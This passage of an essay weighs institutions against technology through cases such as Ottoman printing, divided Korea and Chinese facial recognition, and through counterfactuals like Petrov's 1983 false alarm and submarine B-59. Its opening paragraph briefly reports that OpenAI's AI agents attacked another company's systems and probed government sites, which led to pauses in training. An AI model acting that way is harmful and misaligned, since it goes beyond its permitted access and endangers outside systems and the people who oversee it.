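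Both sides of this dispute treat artificial intelligence as an important test. Barnett and colleagues expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind, while Drago thinks people can still choose which kind to build. Some developers held back in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked another company's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated limits on the speed of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. OpenAI paused training again later that month and, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.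 As of early October, no binding agreement requires its rivals to do the same. The accord that six American technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is voluntary, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and Google announced a new leading model the next day. Pauses of a few weeks don't contradict Barnett and colleagues, who already allow for delays, but a pause that lasted for years while competitors were free to overtake would contradict them.

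## Comparisons of the same technology under different institutions

Two societies can adopt the same technology for different uses. South Korea gets about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear reactors and has no nuclear weapons, while North Korea has nuclear weapons and no commercial reactors.

A pair like this suggests that institutions determine how people use a capability, but it's weak evidence by itself. Nobody assigns institutions to countries at random, so countries with different laws usually differ in wealth, resources and enemies as well. Technology also changes institutions. A country that prints many books may develop a public that insists on a free press, and someone who studied it later might think the free press had come first.

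Ideally, a researcher would randomly assign different laws to two identical societies and then introduce the technology. Since nobody can do this, researchers look for something close to random assignment, such as a border that generals drew for military reasons, or weather that keeps protesters at home.

### Movable type in East Asia and Europe

East Asian printers had movable type long before Europeans did. A Chinese writer described Bi Sheng's clay type in 1088, and Koreans were casting metal type well before Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1480 more than 110 presses were running in western Europe, and the price of books was falling. Most Chinese printers, however, kept carving whole pages into wooden blocks.

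Chinese printers probably preferred wooden blocks to movable type because they needed thousands of different characters, while European printers needed many copies of a few dozen letters. Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, modelled the choice and found that blocks made good commercial sense in China. His model also predicts the special circumstances in which Chinese printers did use movable type. But he finds that blocks didn't make printing more expensive, so they can't explain why China produced fewer books than Europe.

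If the cost of printing doesn't explain the difference between China and Europe, what people wanted to read or what rulers allowed may explain it. Xu concludes in *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840* that centralised censorship probably slowed the growth of education and skills in China. That is plausible, but China and Europe differed in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of censorship.

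Korea looks like a better test. Hippe (2015), in *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West*, points out that Korea had an alphabet as well as metal type, and still had no printing revolution. But the alphabet dates only from the 1440s, and educated Koreans kept writing mainly in Chinese characters for centuries, so printers gained little from it. The royal government also ran the main type foundry and printed largely for officials and scholars, so it didn't need to find more customers.

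European printers needed customers. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025) finds that the economics of printing encouraged them to make shorter, simpler books for poorer and less educated readers, and to trade different titles over long distances instead of competing locally with the same ones. This supports a limited version of fixed use, because the machine favoured some kinds of book. But this effect depended on a market, which the Korean court's press could ignore.

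Governments and churches tried to control European printing too. According to Hippe, the Catholic Church was Gutenberg's first customer, and it took more than 70 years to adapt its censorship to the press. He compares Jan Hus and Martin Luther, who made similar arguments against the Church. The authorities burned Hus and his writings before the press existed. A century later, Luther's pamphlets spread in thousands of copies, too many to burn. Luther also had a powerful prince to protect him, so the press alone may not explain the difference. Political division protected printers as well, since one who got into trouble in one state could move to another.

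### Why the Ottomans printed so little in Arabic script

Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a printing press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. But the Ottoman state didn't officially allow anyone to print Turkish, then written in Arabic script, until the 1720s. İbrahim Müteferrika, who received the permission with a partner, published his first book in 1729, almost 280 years after Gutenberg began printing.

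Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the Ottoman delay in adopting printing by the sultan's need for revenue. Religious scholars passed on knowledge largely by word of mouth, and they taught people that the sultan had a right to tax them. Cheap books would have weakened the scholars' control over knowledge and made taxes harder to collect.

In their model, θ measures how productively the ruler lets people use a new technology. It equals 1 if he bans the technology and θ* if he allows every use. His revenue is proportional to

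R(θ) = θe^(γθ),

where γ is negative if the technology undermines his legitimacy. The first θ represents the larger economy, and the exponential represents the share of it that he can collect. When γ is negative, revenue is highest at θ = −1/γ.

Suppose that unrestricted printing would double output, so θ* is 2. If γ is −0.3, the ruler's revenue peaks beyond 2, so he allows every use. If γ is −0.8, he maximises revenue by restricting printing so that output rises by only a quarter. Allowing every use would double output but reduce his revenue by about 10 per cent. If γ is below −1, he bans printing.

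The model can explain why the same sultans were quick to adopt guns. Most Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried firearms by the mid-sixteenth century. Guns helped the sultan conquer land and collect taxes, so they raised both parts of his revenue. Their quick adoption is good evidence against the old idea that the Ottomans simply disliked new technology. Coşgel and colleagues add that European rulers already depended less on the Church when printing arrived, and that the sultans relaxed their restrictions on printing after religious scholars had lost standing and provincial notables had become more useful. But nobody has measured γ. Coşgel and colleagues infer it from the history it is supposed to explain, which makes the model hard to refute.

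Historians also doubt that the sultans ever banned printing. Many books say that Bayezid II banned it in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death, but nobody has found either decree. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* traces the story to a French friar, André Thevet, who told it in 1584 and dated the first decree to 1483. Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) follows the rumour from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottoman writers and then to modern historians. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes her argument that Europeans used the supposed ban to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy.

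Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge these doubts but think there must have been some severe restriction. They point out that the permit of the 1720s compares printing to a bride who would be unveiled and not hidden again. The phrase suggests that printing had been restricted, though an official could also have written it about a craft that few Muslims had taken up.

Weak demand is the main rival explanation. In *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Ayalon treats Müteferrika's press as something of an accident in a society that wasn't ready for it, and thinks the real history of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire began a century later. Wages were lower than in north-western Europe, and historians estimate that even around 1800 only 2 or 3 per cent of people could read. If a ban had been the main obstacle, we would expect many books once it ended, but the industry produced only 33 in the rest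 of the century.

On the other hand, the state still licensed printers individually and excluded religious subjects, which would probably have sold best, until 1802. In the decade after it founded an official newspaper press in 1831, six new presses published 278 books. Both explanations therefore have some support. The case is fairly good evidence that a machine can stay marginal for almost three centuries where rulers fear it and few people can read, but it is poor evidence that a decree can suppress a useful machine for that long.

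### Literacy on either side of a border

In *Imperial Rule and Long-Run Development*, Popescu and Popa (2022) studied the effect of Ottoman rule on education by comparing districts on either side of the former Habsburg-Ottoman frontier in what is now Romania. They argue that military considerations determined where the frontier ran, and found that trade routes had been about equally dense on both sides beforehand. Places close to the frontier should therefore have been much alike, apart from the empire that ruled them.

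In 1930, 67 per cent of people on the formerly Habsburg side could read, compared with 51 per cent on the formerly Ottoman side. Estimates of the effect of Ottoman rule on literacy range from about 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the districts compared. Oddly, the average literacy rates in 1910 were almost identical.

More Germans and Hungarians lived on the Habsburg side, so the gap might reflect differences in population rather than government. The lowest estimate, which comes from matching districts with similar populations and climates, suggests that perhaps half of the gap had causes other than government.

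Popescu and Popa argue that the late spread of printing was an important reason for low literacy under the Ottomans. Comparing the two sides of the border can't establish this, because taxes, schools and courts also changed there. Most people on the Ottoman side were Christians who didn't use Arabic script, and the principality of Wallachia had a press by 1508. The comparison is better evidence that government affects education than that printing does.

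A later government can also change the result. Popescu and Nikolić, in *When do imperial legacies fade?*, studied the 1739 frontier in what became Yugoslavia. In 1931 literacy was about 41 percentage points lower on the formerly Ottoman side. Mass schooling after the Second World War greatly reduced the gap in Orthodox Christian areas, whose people the new state included in its national project, but it persisted in Muslim areas.

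### Nuclear power in France and Germany

France and West Germany both built most of their nuclear power stations around American light-water designs. France now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany once got close to a third from it, but closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements in France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. He argued that similar movements had different effects because they faced different political institutions. The French government could make decisions centrally and have a state-owned company carry them out. In West Germany, opponents could use the courts and regional governments to delay a power station for years.

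Fuel supplies may explain the difference between French and German nuclear power as much as institutions do. Germany had plenty of coal, while France had little fuel of its own when oil prices soared in 1973. France's reactors then created a large workforce and a powerful company with good reason to defend them, so present French support for nuclear power is weak evidence of why France chose it.

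The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha avoided some of these problems by studying Germany alone. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the German government shut down several reactors and decided to close the rest. The accident changed German policy but not the reactors themselves, so its timing was close to random for the power industry. The economists used hourly data on power stations to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost of €3–8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution killed more people.

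France kept its reactors after the same accident. The contrast with Germany shows that a rich country can give up a major technology while its neighbour relies on it, and that the choice can affect thousands of lives. But Germany had substitutes for nuclear power, so the case doesn't contradict Barnett and colleagues.

### One peninsula, two governments

The division of Korea is unusually close to an experiment that splits one society by chance. In August 1945 two American officers quickly chose the 38th parallel to separate the Soviet and American occupation zones. People on both sides shared a language and a long history, and the North started with more of the heavy industry and hydroelectric power. The Bank of Korea now estimates that average income in the South is nearly thirty times that in the North.

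The two governments also differ in what they let people do with the same technology. Millions of North Koreans have mobile phones, but nearly all can connect only to a domestic network. Software on the phones blocks files that the state hasn't approved and records what people open. South Koreans can use similar phones to read almost anything.

It's much harder to say which institutions made the difference. South Korea was a dictatorship during most of its rapid growth, so democracy can't be the whole explanation. It also had American protection and could sell to American and Japanese consumers, while North Korea depended on Soviet help until around 1991 and later came under heavy sanctions. Alliances probably account for part of the nuclear contrast, because the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme in the 1970s. The comparison is strong evidence that a whole political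 system, together with its allies and enemies, can change how people use technology for eighty years, but it is weak evidence about the effect of any single law.

### When technology arrives and how much people use it

Larger studies reduce the risk of relying on one unusual pair. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri examined how technologies spread across many countries over two centuries. They estimated how long each technology took to reach each country and how intensively people there used it afterwards.

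They found that the delay between a technology's arrival in rich countries and in poor ones had become much shorter, but the gap in how much people used it had widened. The first finding is what we would expect if capabilities eventually reach everybody. The second is evidence against the idea that a society's use of a technology follows automatically from having it.

Income is a rival explanation for the gap in use, because poor people can afford fewer machines. Comin and Mestieri argue that causation also runs the other way, with slow and limited adoption explaining most of the growth in the income gap since 1820. Their results therefore show a large difference in use, but not how much of it institutions caused.

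Competition between states limits how far a government can hold technology back. Milner and Solstad tested this with 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated power was in a few states each year, and treated a more even spread as a sign of stronger competition.

When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, the use of new technologies grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.3, fast enough to double in about 13 years instead of nearly 17. The relationship was about 20 per cent stronger without televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign threat.

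The balance of power isn't random either, and technology affects it. Their usual measure of power includes steel production and energy use, so they recalculated it without those two components. They also left out each country's own power. Neither change altered the main result. They also found that changes in the balance of power helped predict later adoption, but not the reverse. They accept that this test establishes the order of events, not their cause.

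Sweden is their detailed example. Its parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and opponents warned that trains might spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the parliament that met the following month was soon willing to fund railways. One supporter compared them to fortifications. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

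This is fairly good evidence that outside threats can overcome domestic resistance, but governments still have considerable freedom. The main model explains only about 9 per cent of the yearly variation in adoption between countries and technologies. Much of the rest may be noise, but some of it is domestic politics. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by Comin and Bart Hobijn that the effect of lobbying is equivalent to half of the variation in how technology spreads. Figures of this kind also count machines, so a telephone tapped by the police counts the same as any other.

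### Robots in American and German factories

A machine's effect on workers can depend on where they live. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated from American regional data that, between 1990 and 2007, one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no effect of robots on total employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014. German factories lost jobs, but service companies gained them, and many factory workers moved to a different job with the same employer.

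A region might buy robots because its economy is doing well or badly for other reasons. To account for this, both teams used the spread of robots in the same industries in other countries, which local conditions shouldn't affect. German unions and works councils, which represent employees inside a company, may have encouraged employers to retrain workers. But Germany also exports many cars and machines, and strong foreign demand could have protected jobs in the same period. The two studies measure the effects of robots well, but the effects of labour institutions much less well.

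### Facial recognition in China and the European Union

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition, and found that local authorities bought more of the technology after protests. They also asked whether these purchases reduced later protest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to study how facial recognition affects unrest. Simply comparing places with more and fewer cameras would mislead, because officials may buy the most cameras where they expect trouble. People are less likely to protest in bad weather, and local officials can't control it, so the weather changes the amount of unrest for reasons unrelated to politics. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The companies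 that won the contracts also later developed more software, including products for private customers.

The last result shows how institutions and technology can reinforce each other. A government that wants to control protest pays for facial recognition, which improves the technology and makes the government more secure. Weather helps separate the two directions of causation, but it can't rule out that places that bought cameras also strengthened their police in other ways.

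Police in the European Union can obtain much the same technology. Since February 2025 the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited them from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as searching for a kidnapped person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Even then they normally need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or an independent authority. The act sets looser limits on using facial recognition to search recorded footage. It also bans companies from building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

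Countries' laws on facial recognition may differ more than their police's use of it. In March 2025 Hungary, an EU member, passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Pride marches. Critics argued that this broke the EU's rules. Beraja and colleagues compared places within China, so their study doesn't measure what would happen under European law. To estimate that, researchers would need records of how often European police used the technology before and after the EU's ban and, preferably, the same records from a similar country without a ban.

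### Why decades of difference don't establish centuries

Most of these differences are recent. The facial recognition study covers less than a decade, the French and German nuclear industries diverged over about fifty years, and Korea has been divided for 81 years. A permanent difference and one that fades slowly would look much the same over such periods. If a gap halved every 200 years, about 76 per cent of it would remain after 80 years, but only 3 per cent after 1,000.

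The Ottoman delay in printing was longer than any of the others, but it did end. The literacy gap in Romania shrank to about 4 percentage points by 1977 and had disappeared by 2002. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the gap had to close once nearly everyone could read. In 2002, people on the formerly Ottoman side were still about 5 percentage points more likely to have less than a primary education.

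All these societies were also still receiving new technologies. A new technology can make an old difference irrelevant, as when someone who has never used a landline buys a mobile phone. It can also strengthen one, as facial recognition may for a government that already controls protest. If technological development were complete, no new inventions would disturb existing institutions, and differences between societies might last much longer.

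## Historical cases where order or luck may have decided the outcome

Researchers could compare the two societies on either side of the Korean border. But most events that might have changed world history happened only once, so to judge how much they mattered, researchers have to compare what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise.

### Judging claims about what might have been

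People can invent alternative histories to suit almost any theory, so political scientists have looked for rules for judging them. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria, which the University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) goes through one by one. A good counterfactual states exactly what changes and what follows from it, and alters as few well-established facts as possible. The principles linking the change to its result should be compatible with the change and with one another, agree with accepted theory and statistics, and make predictions that can be tested elsewhere. In practice, this mostly means checking that the change is small and fits the known facts, and that each step from it to the supposed result is believable.

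The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because people would have had strong reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too. Fogel's explanation therefore undermines his assumption that there were no railways.

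Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, uses the example of Mozart to show why long counterfactual chains are improbable. If Mozart had lived to 65, he might have founded a style that displaced romanticism, nationalism might then have been milder, and Europe might have avoided both world wars. Even if each of five such steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have only about a 3 per cent chance of occurring. With eight steps, the chance would be 0.4 per cent. Lebow adds that the actual history still wasn't inevitable. If Mozart had lived longer, the world might well have been very different, but nobody could say how.

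A change can also remove the event it is supposed to affect. Richard Nixon narrowly lost the 1960 presidential election. It is reasonable to think that as president he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but Lebow points out that he would probably also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had brought down Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Later events can undo a change too. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that Spain could have conquered England in 1588 with better weather or better decisions, but that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, under Philip II's much less capable successor.

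The rule about small changes has exceptions, because a far-fetched change can still help to explain something. A biologist can work out what would have happened to a bacterial colony if it had been twice as large at noon, even though it could not have grown that large by then. But only a small change can show that history might easily have gone another way.

### Vaccines before ocean voyages, and rockets before the bomb

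Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He suggests that if vaccines had come first, people could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Chinese doctors were inoculating people against smallpox by 1549, and may have started several centuries earlier.

Somebody could plausibly have discovered a smallpox vaccine before Columbus sailed in 1492. Edward Jenner made his in 1796 by taking material from a cowpox sore and putting it into cuts on a boy's arm, a method that needed no eighteenth-century equipment.

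The effect that an earlier smallpox vaccine would have had in the Americas is more doubtful. Europeans would have had to notice that the method worked, keep the vaccine alive on a voyage of several weeks, and be willing to give it to people they were conquering. Spain eventually did all of this. In 1803 it sent the vaccine to its American colonies in the arms of 22 orphan boys, whom the doctors infected in turn so that there was always a fresh sore to take it from. Cortés probably would not have taken the same trouble in 1519. The vaccine would also have done nothing against measles, typhus or influenza. If smallpox caused half of the deaths and the vaccine reached a third of the people in time, it would have prevented about a sixth of the deaths. That could have been millions of people, but most of the deaths would still have happened.

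Sandberg also imagines a world that developed space rockets before it discovered radioactivity and built nuclear weapons. People might then have had settlements beyond the Earth by the time they had the bomb, which would have made extinction through nuclear war much less likely.

Large rockets came slightly before the nuclear bomb. Germany successfully launched a V-2 in October 1942, almost three years before the first nuclear test. But to protect humanity, a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth had to come before the bomb, and nobody has built one in the 81 years since that test. The bomb would therefore have had to arrive at least eighty years later than it did, which is a large change given that physicists had been studying radioactivity since 1896.

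The suggestion about rockets also has the same flaw as Fogel's. The Soviet Union designed the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 to carry a nuclear warhead, and both superpowers paid for large rockets mainly because they had bombs to put on them. Without the bomb, spaceflight would probably have developed more slowly. Sandberg offers both ideas only as illustrations. A weaker form of the vaccine idea meets the criteria, but the rocket idea mostly doesn't.

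### The discovery of fission on the eve of a war

Nuclear fission is a better case, because discovering it a few years earlier or later might have changed a great deal. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, six years and seven months after the discovery, and dropped two on Japan in August.

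Physicists could easily have discovered fission sooner. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. In one experiment, the Rome group covered their uranium with aluminium foil to block its natural radiation. The foil also stopped the fragments that would have revealed fission, so a change as small as leaving it off could have led to an earlier discovery.

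The later steps are much less clear. If the bomb had still taken six years and seven months, a discovery in mid-1934 would have led to one in early 1941. But the actual project was quick because the United States was at war and spent about $2 billion on it. Few governments would have spent that much on an unproven idea during the Depression. It is also hard to say which country would have been first. Germany had many of the world's best physicists, but in 1933 it had started driving out those who were Jewish.

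If nobody had recognised fission until the end of 1941, the United States could hardly have had a bomb by August 1945. The war with Japan would have ended in some other way, and the first bomb would probably have appeared in peacetime, in 1948 or later, without anyone having seen what it did to a city. The nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes might not have developed without Hiroshima. People might have been slower to regard the bomb as a special kind of weapon, and a government might have tried it in a later war, when more than one country had it.

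Chance could probably have shifted the discovery of fission by only a few years in either direction. A delay of much more than three years is unlikely, because Irène Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris came very close to the discovery in 1938 and several other groups were doing similar experiments. The timing mattered so much because a world war happened to begin within those few years.

### Solar power and quantum-safe encryption

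Governments deliberately changed when solar power became cheap. According to Sandberg, their original motive may have been the worry that fossil fuels would run out, while pollution and climate change became strong motives later. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 a German law guaranteed people who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. German politics might easily have gone differently, since the Green Party, which pushed for the law, had first joined the national government only in 1998.

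Solar module prices have fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total shipments, which is unusually good statistical support for the claim that subsidies made panels cheap. If the subsidies paid for five doublings that wouldn't otherwise have happened, modules would cost about three times as much without them.

Solar panel sales grew fairly steadily for decades, so it is hard to tell whether prices fell because people bought more panels or because time passed. If shipments double every three years, a fall of 20 per cent per doubling looks the same as a fall of about 7 per cent a year. Some of that yearly fall could have come from better materials and from techniques the computer chip industry was developing anyway. Sandberg also notes that survivorship bias can contribute to such curves, since people tend to draw them for products that succeeded.

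The subsidies very probably made solar power cheap sooner, perhaps by a decade or more, because they paid for factories that had few other customers. The curve alone isn't enough to establish how much sooner. Even ten years would matter for a long time, since much of the carbon dioxide that power stations release stays in the air for centuries.

Nobody yet knows whether quantum-safe encryption will be in place before quantum computers can break today's codes. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the codes that now protect most internet traffic. Very few people were working on such computers, and the discovery could well have come later. Because it came early, cryptographers had decades to prepare. The American National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first finished standards for quantum-safe encryption in August 2024.

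Adoption of quantum-safe cryptography has been uneven. By 2026 all the main web browsers could use a quantum-safe method to agree on a secret key with a website. The internet company Cloudflare reported late in 2025 that more than half of the web traffic people sent through its network was protected this way. But nearly all websites still prove their identity with older digital signatures, and many banks, factories and government offices depend on equipment they can't easily update. American and British plans from earlier in the decade called for finishing the change by 2035.

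Spies can store messages and decrypt them later, so anything an office sends before it switches encryption will stay at risk afterwards. The order of discovery gave people a long head start, but about thirty years of it have already passed.

### Dangers that turned out milder than they might have been

People are sometimes lucky because of a fact about nature that nobody had checked. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as safe coolants for refrigerators. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned only in 1974 that chlorine from these compounds would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

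In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen considered what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone dozens of times more effectively than chlorine. He thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

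If the total amount released doubled every five years and bromine is sixty times as destructive as chlorine, the bromine compounds would have done the same damage about thirty years sooner. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, so damage on that scale would have occurred in the mid-1950s, when nobody was looking for it.

The outcome Crutzen imagined, with bromine used in place of chlorine, was less likely than his remark suggests. Bromine is much scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so companies had good reason to prefer chlorine for a mass product. Many bromine compounds also break down before they reach the ozone layer. Companies made some long-lived ones, called halons, for fire extinguishers, but in far smaller amounts. Humanity was lucky mainly because the cheaper element was also the less harmful one.

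Sandberg makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Their materials are rare and hard to refine, but he sees no reason physicists could have known in advance that there was no easier way to build a bomb, like the one in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example.

Nearly two billion years ago, a nuclear chain reaction ran naturally in a deposit of uranium ore in what is now Gabon. At that time more than 3 per cent of natural uranium was uranium-235, the type that splits most easily. That share has since fallen to 0.7 per cent because uranium-235 decays faster than the rest. Raising it from 0.7 to 3 per cent takes more than half of the work of making uranium suitable for a bomb, so an intelligent species living on Earth when the Gabon reactor was running would have had less than half of that work left to do.

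In this example, people committed themselves to a line of research before they knew how dangerous the result would be. Someone who starts on a new technology today may be in the same position. The example doesn't show how easily events could have gone differently, because no small change in human history could have made bomb materials easier to produce.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system, which had come into service only that year, reported one American missile launch, then another, and eventually five. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He judged the alarm false and, by most accounts, told his superiors so.

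In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think the satellite probably detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up to produce this reflection. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite in a different position so that it could always see the American missile fields from two angles.

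In the popular version, Petrov's orders required him to report an attack, and his report would have set off full retaliation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word "LAUNCH" on the screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. But Forden and his co-authors say it is unclear who had the authority to launch at the time, and they think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov later recalled officers there calling him for more information.

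At least three levels of command separated Petrov's bunker from any decision. Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. An alarm could have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command readying the forces to fire. But if they had followed their usual plans, they would not have launched a missile until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

Replacing Petrov with an officer who believed the satellites is a small change, but it would have caused a war only if the higher levels of command had also believed the alarm and the leaders had abandoned their plans within minutes. Ground radars could detect real warheads up to 15 minutes before they landed, so by then the leaders would have known that the radars had detected none.

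Suppose each of the three levels had a 20 per cent chance of accepting the alarm. If they judged it independently, the chance that all three would accept it would be 0.8 per cent. If they all relied on the same satellite data and trusted it equally, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent. How much Petrov mattered therefore depends on how well his superiors would have checked his report, which nobody knows.

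The Soviet leadership was also unusually nervous. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that fear of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn, though Soviet primary sources are still scarce. Frightened leaders might have departed from their plans. Petrov deserves his reputation for good judgement under pressure, since he couldn't know what his superiors would do. But he prevented a nuclear war only if other people would have gone on to make several more mistakes, and the evidence suggests that at least some of those were unlikely.

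### The nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but the submarine commanders later told interviewers that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The crew were fainting from heat and bad air, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow by radio.

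In the usual account, three officers had to agree to fire the submarine's nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The National Interest's *Exposed* explains that two officers' approval would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard. The headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) credits him with the existence of most people alive today.

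None of the main accounts from Soviet submariners describes a vote or a veto. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* contains the account that made the incident famous. Ryurik Ketov gave another in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. Arkhipov's only known public statement is a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*.

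| Who | Where he was | What he said happened |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov, head of radio intelligence on B-59 | Aboard, but not on the conning tower | While still under water, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then consulted Arkhipov and a political officer and decided to surface. |
| Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not aboard | After surfacing, Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down. |
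| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | After surfacing, searchlights blinded the captain, and aircraft fired past the submarine. He could have dived by instinct and taken the shots for an attack. |

Arkhipov doesn't mention his own part in the events or say that the torpedo was nuclear. He was angry that a newspaper had published the story, which he saw as part of a campaign against the Soviet armed forces, so he had a motive to leave things out. Orlov and Ketov didn't see what happened on the conning tower. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

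According to Ketov, Savitsky couldn't get down the narrow stairway quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were in the way, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. If this is right, a clear stairway might have let the order through and changed what happened next. Arkhipov could also have sailed on one of the other three submarines in the brigade.

After that, the torpedo officer would have had to obey. On another of the submarines, B-130, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, and the officer in charge of the nuclear one warned that he couldn't arm it without permission from headquarters. The captain then told his subordinates that he did not intend to fire it, since the explosion would also destroy their own submarine. But the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull, so it is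 uncertain how much authority they had. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that the conditions might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Burr and Blanton put more weight on the danger of an accident, such as an unintended launch by an exhausted crew.

Burr and Blanton say that if a nuclear torpedo had gone off, the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons. American aircraft carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges on board. Whether the fighting would then have spread from the sea to cities depended on Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both wanted to avoid a war.

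Suppose that once Savitsky's order reached the torpedo officer, there was a 50 per cent chance that he would obey, a 50 per cent chance that the torpedo would work and hit something, an 80 per cent chance of a nuclear reply, and a 30 per cent chance that the reply would lead to general war. The chance of general war would then be 6 per cent. These figures are guesses, but the case is stronger than Petrov's because far fewer people had to make a mistake. Savitsky had the weapon on board, had some reason to think that war had begun, and couldn't ask anyone in Moscow.

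A nuclear battle that stayed at sea would also have had lasting effects. It would have ended the period of non-use after only 17 years, when, by Tannenwald's account, the norm against using nuclear weapons was still forming. Later governments might have come to see nuclear weapons as weapons that navies use against each other.

### What survivors can learn from near misses

A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it, so anyone looking back will see a past without such a war, whether the danger was small or large. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

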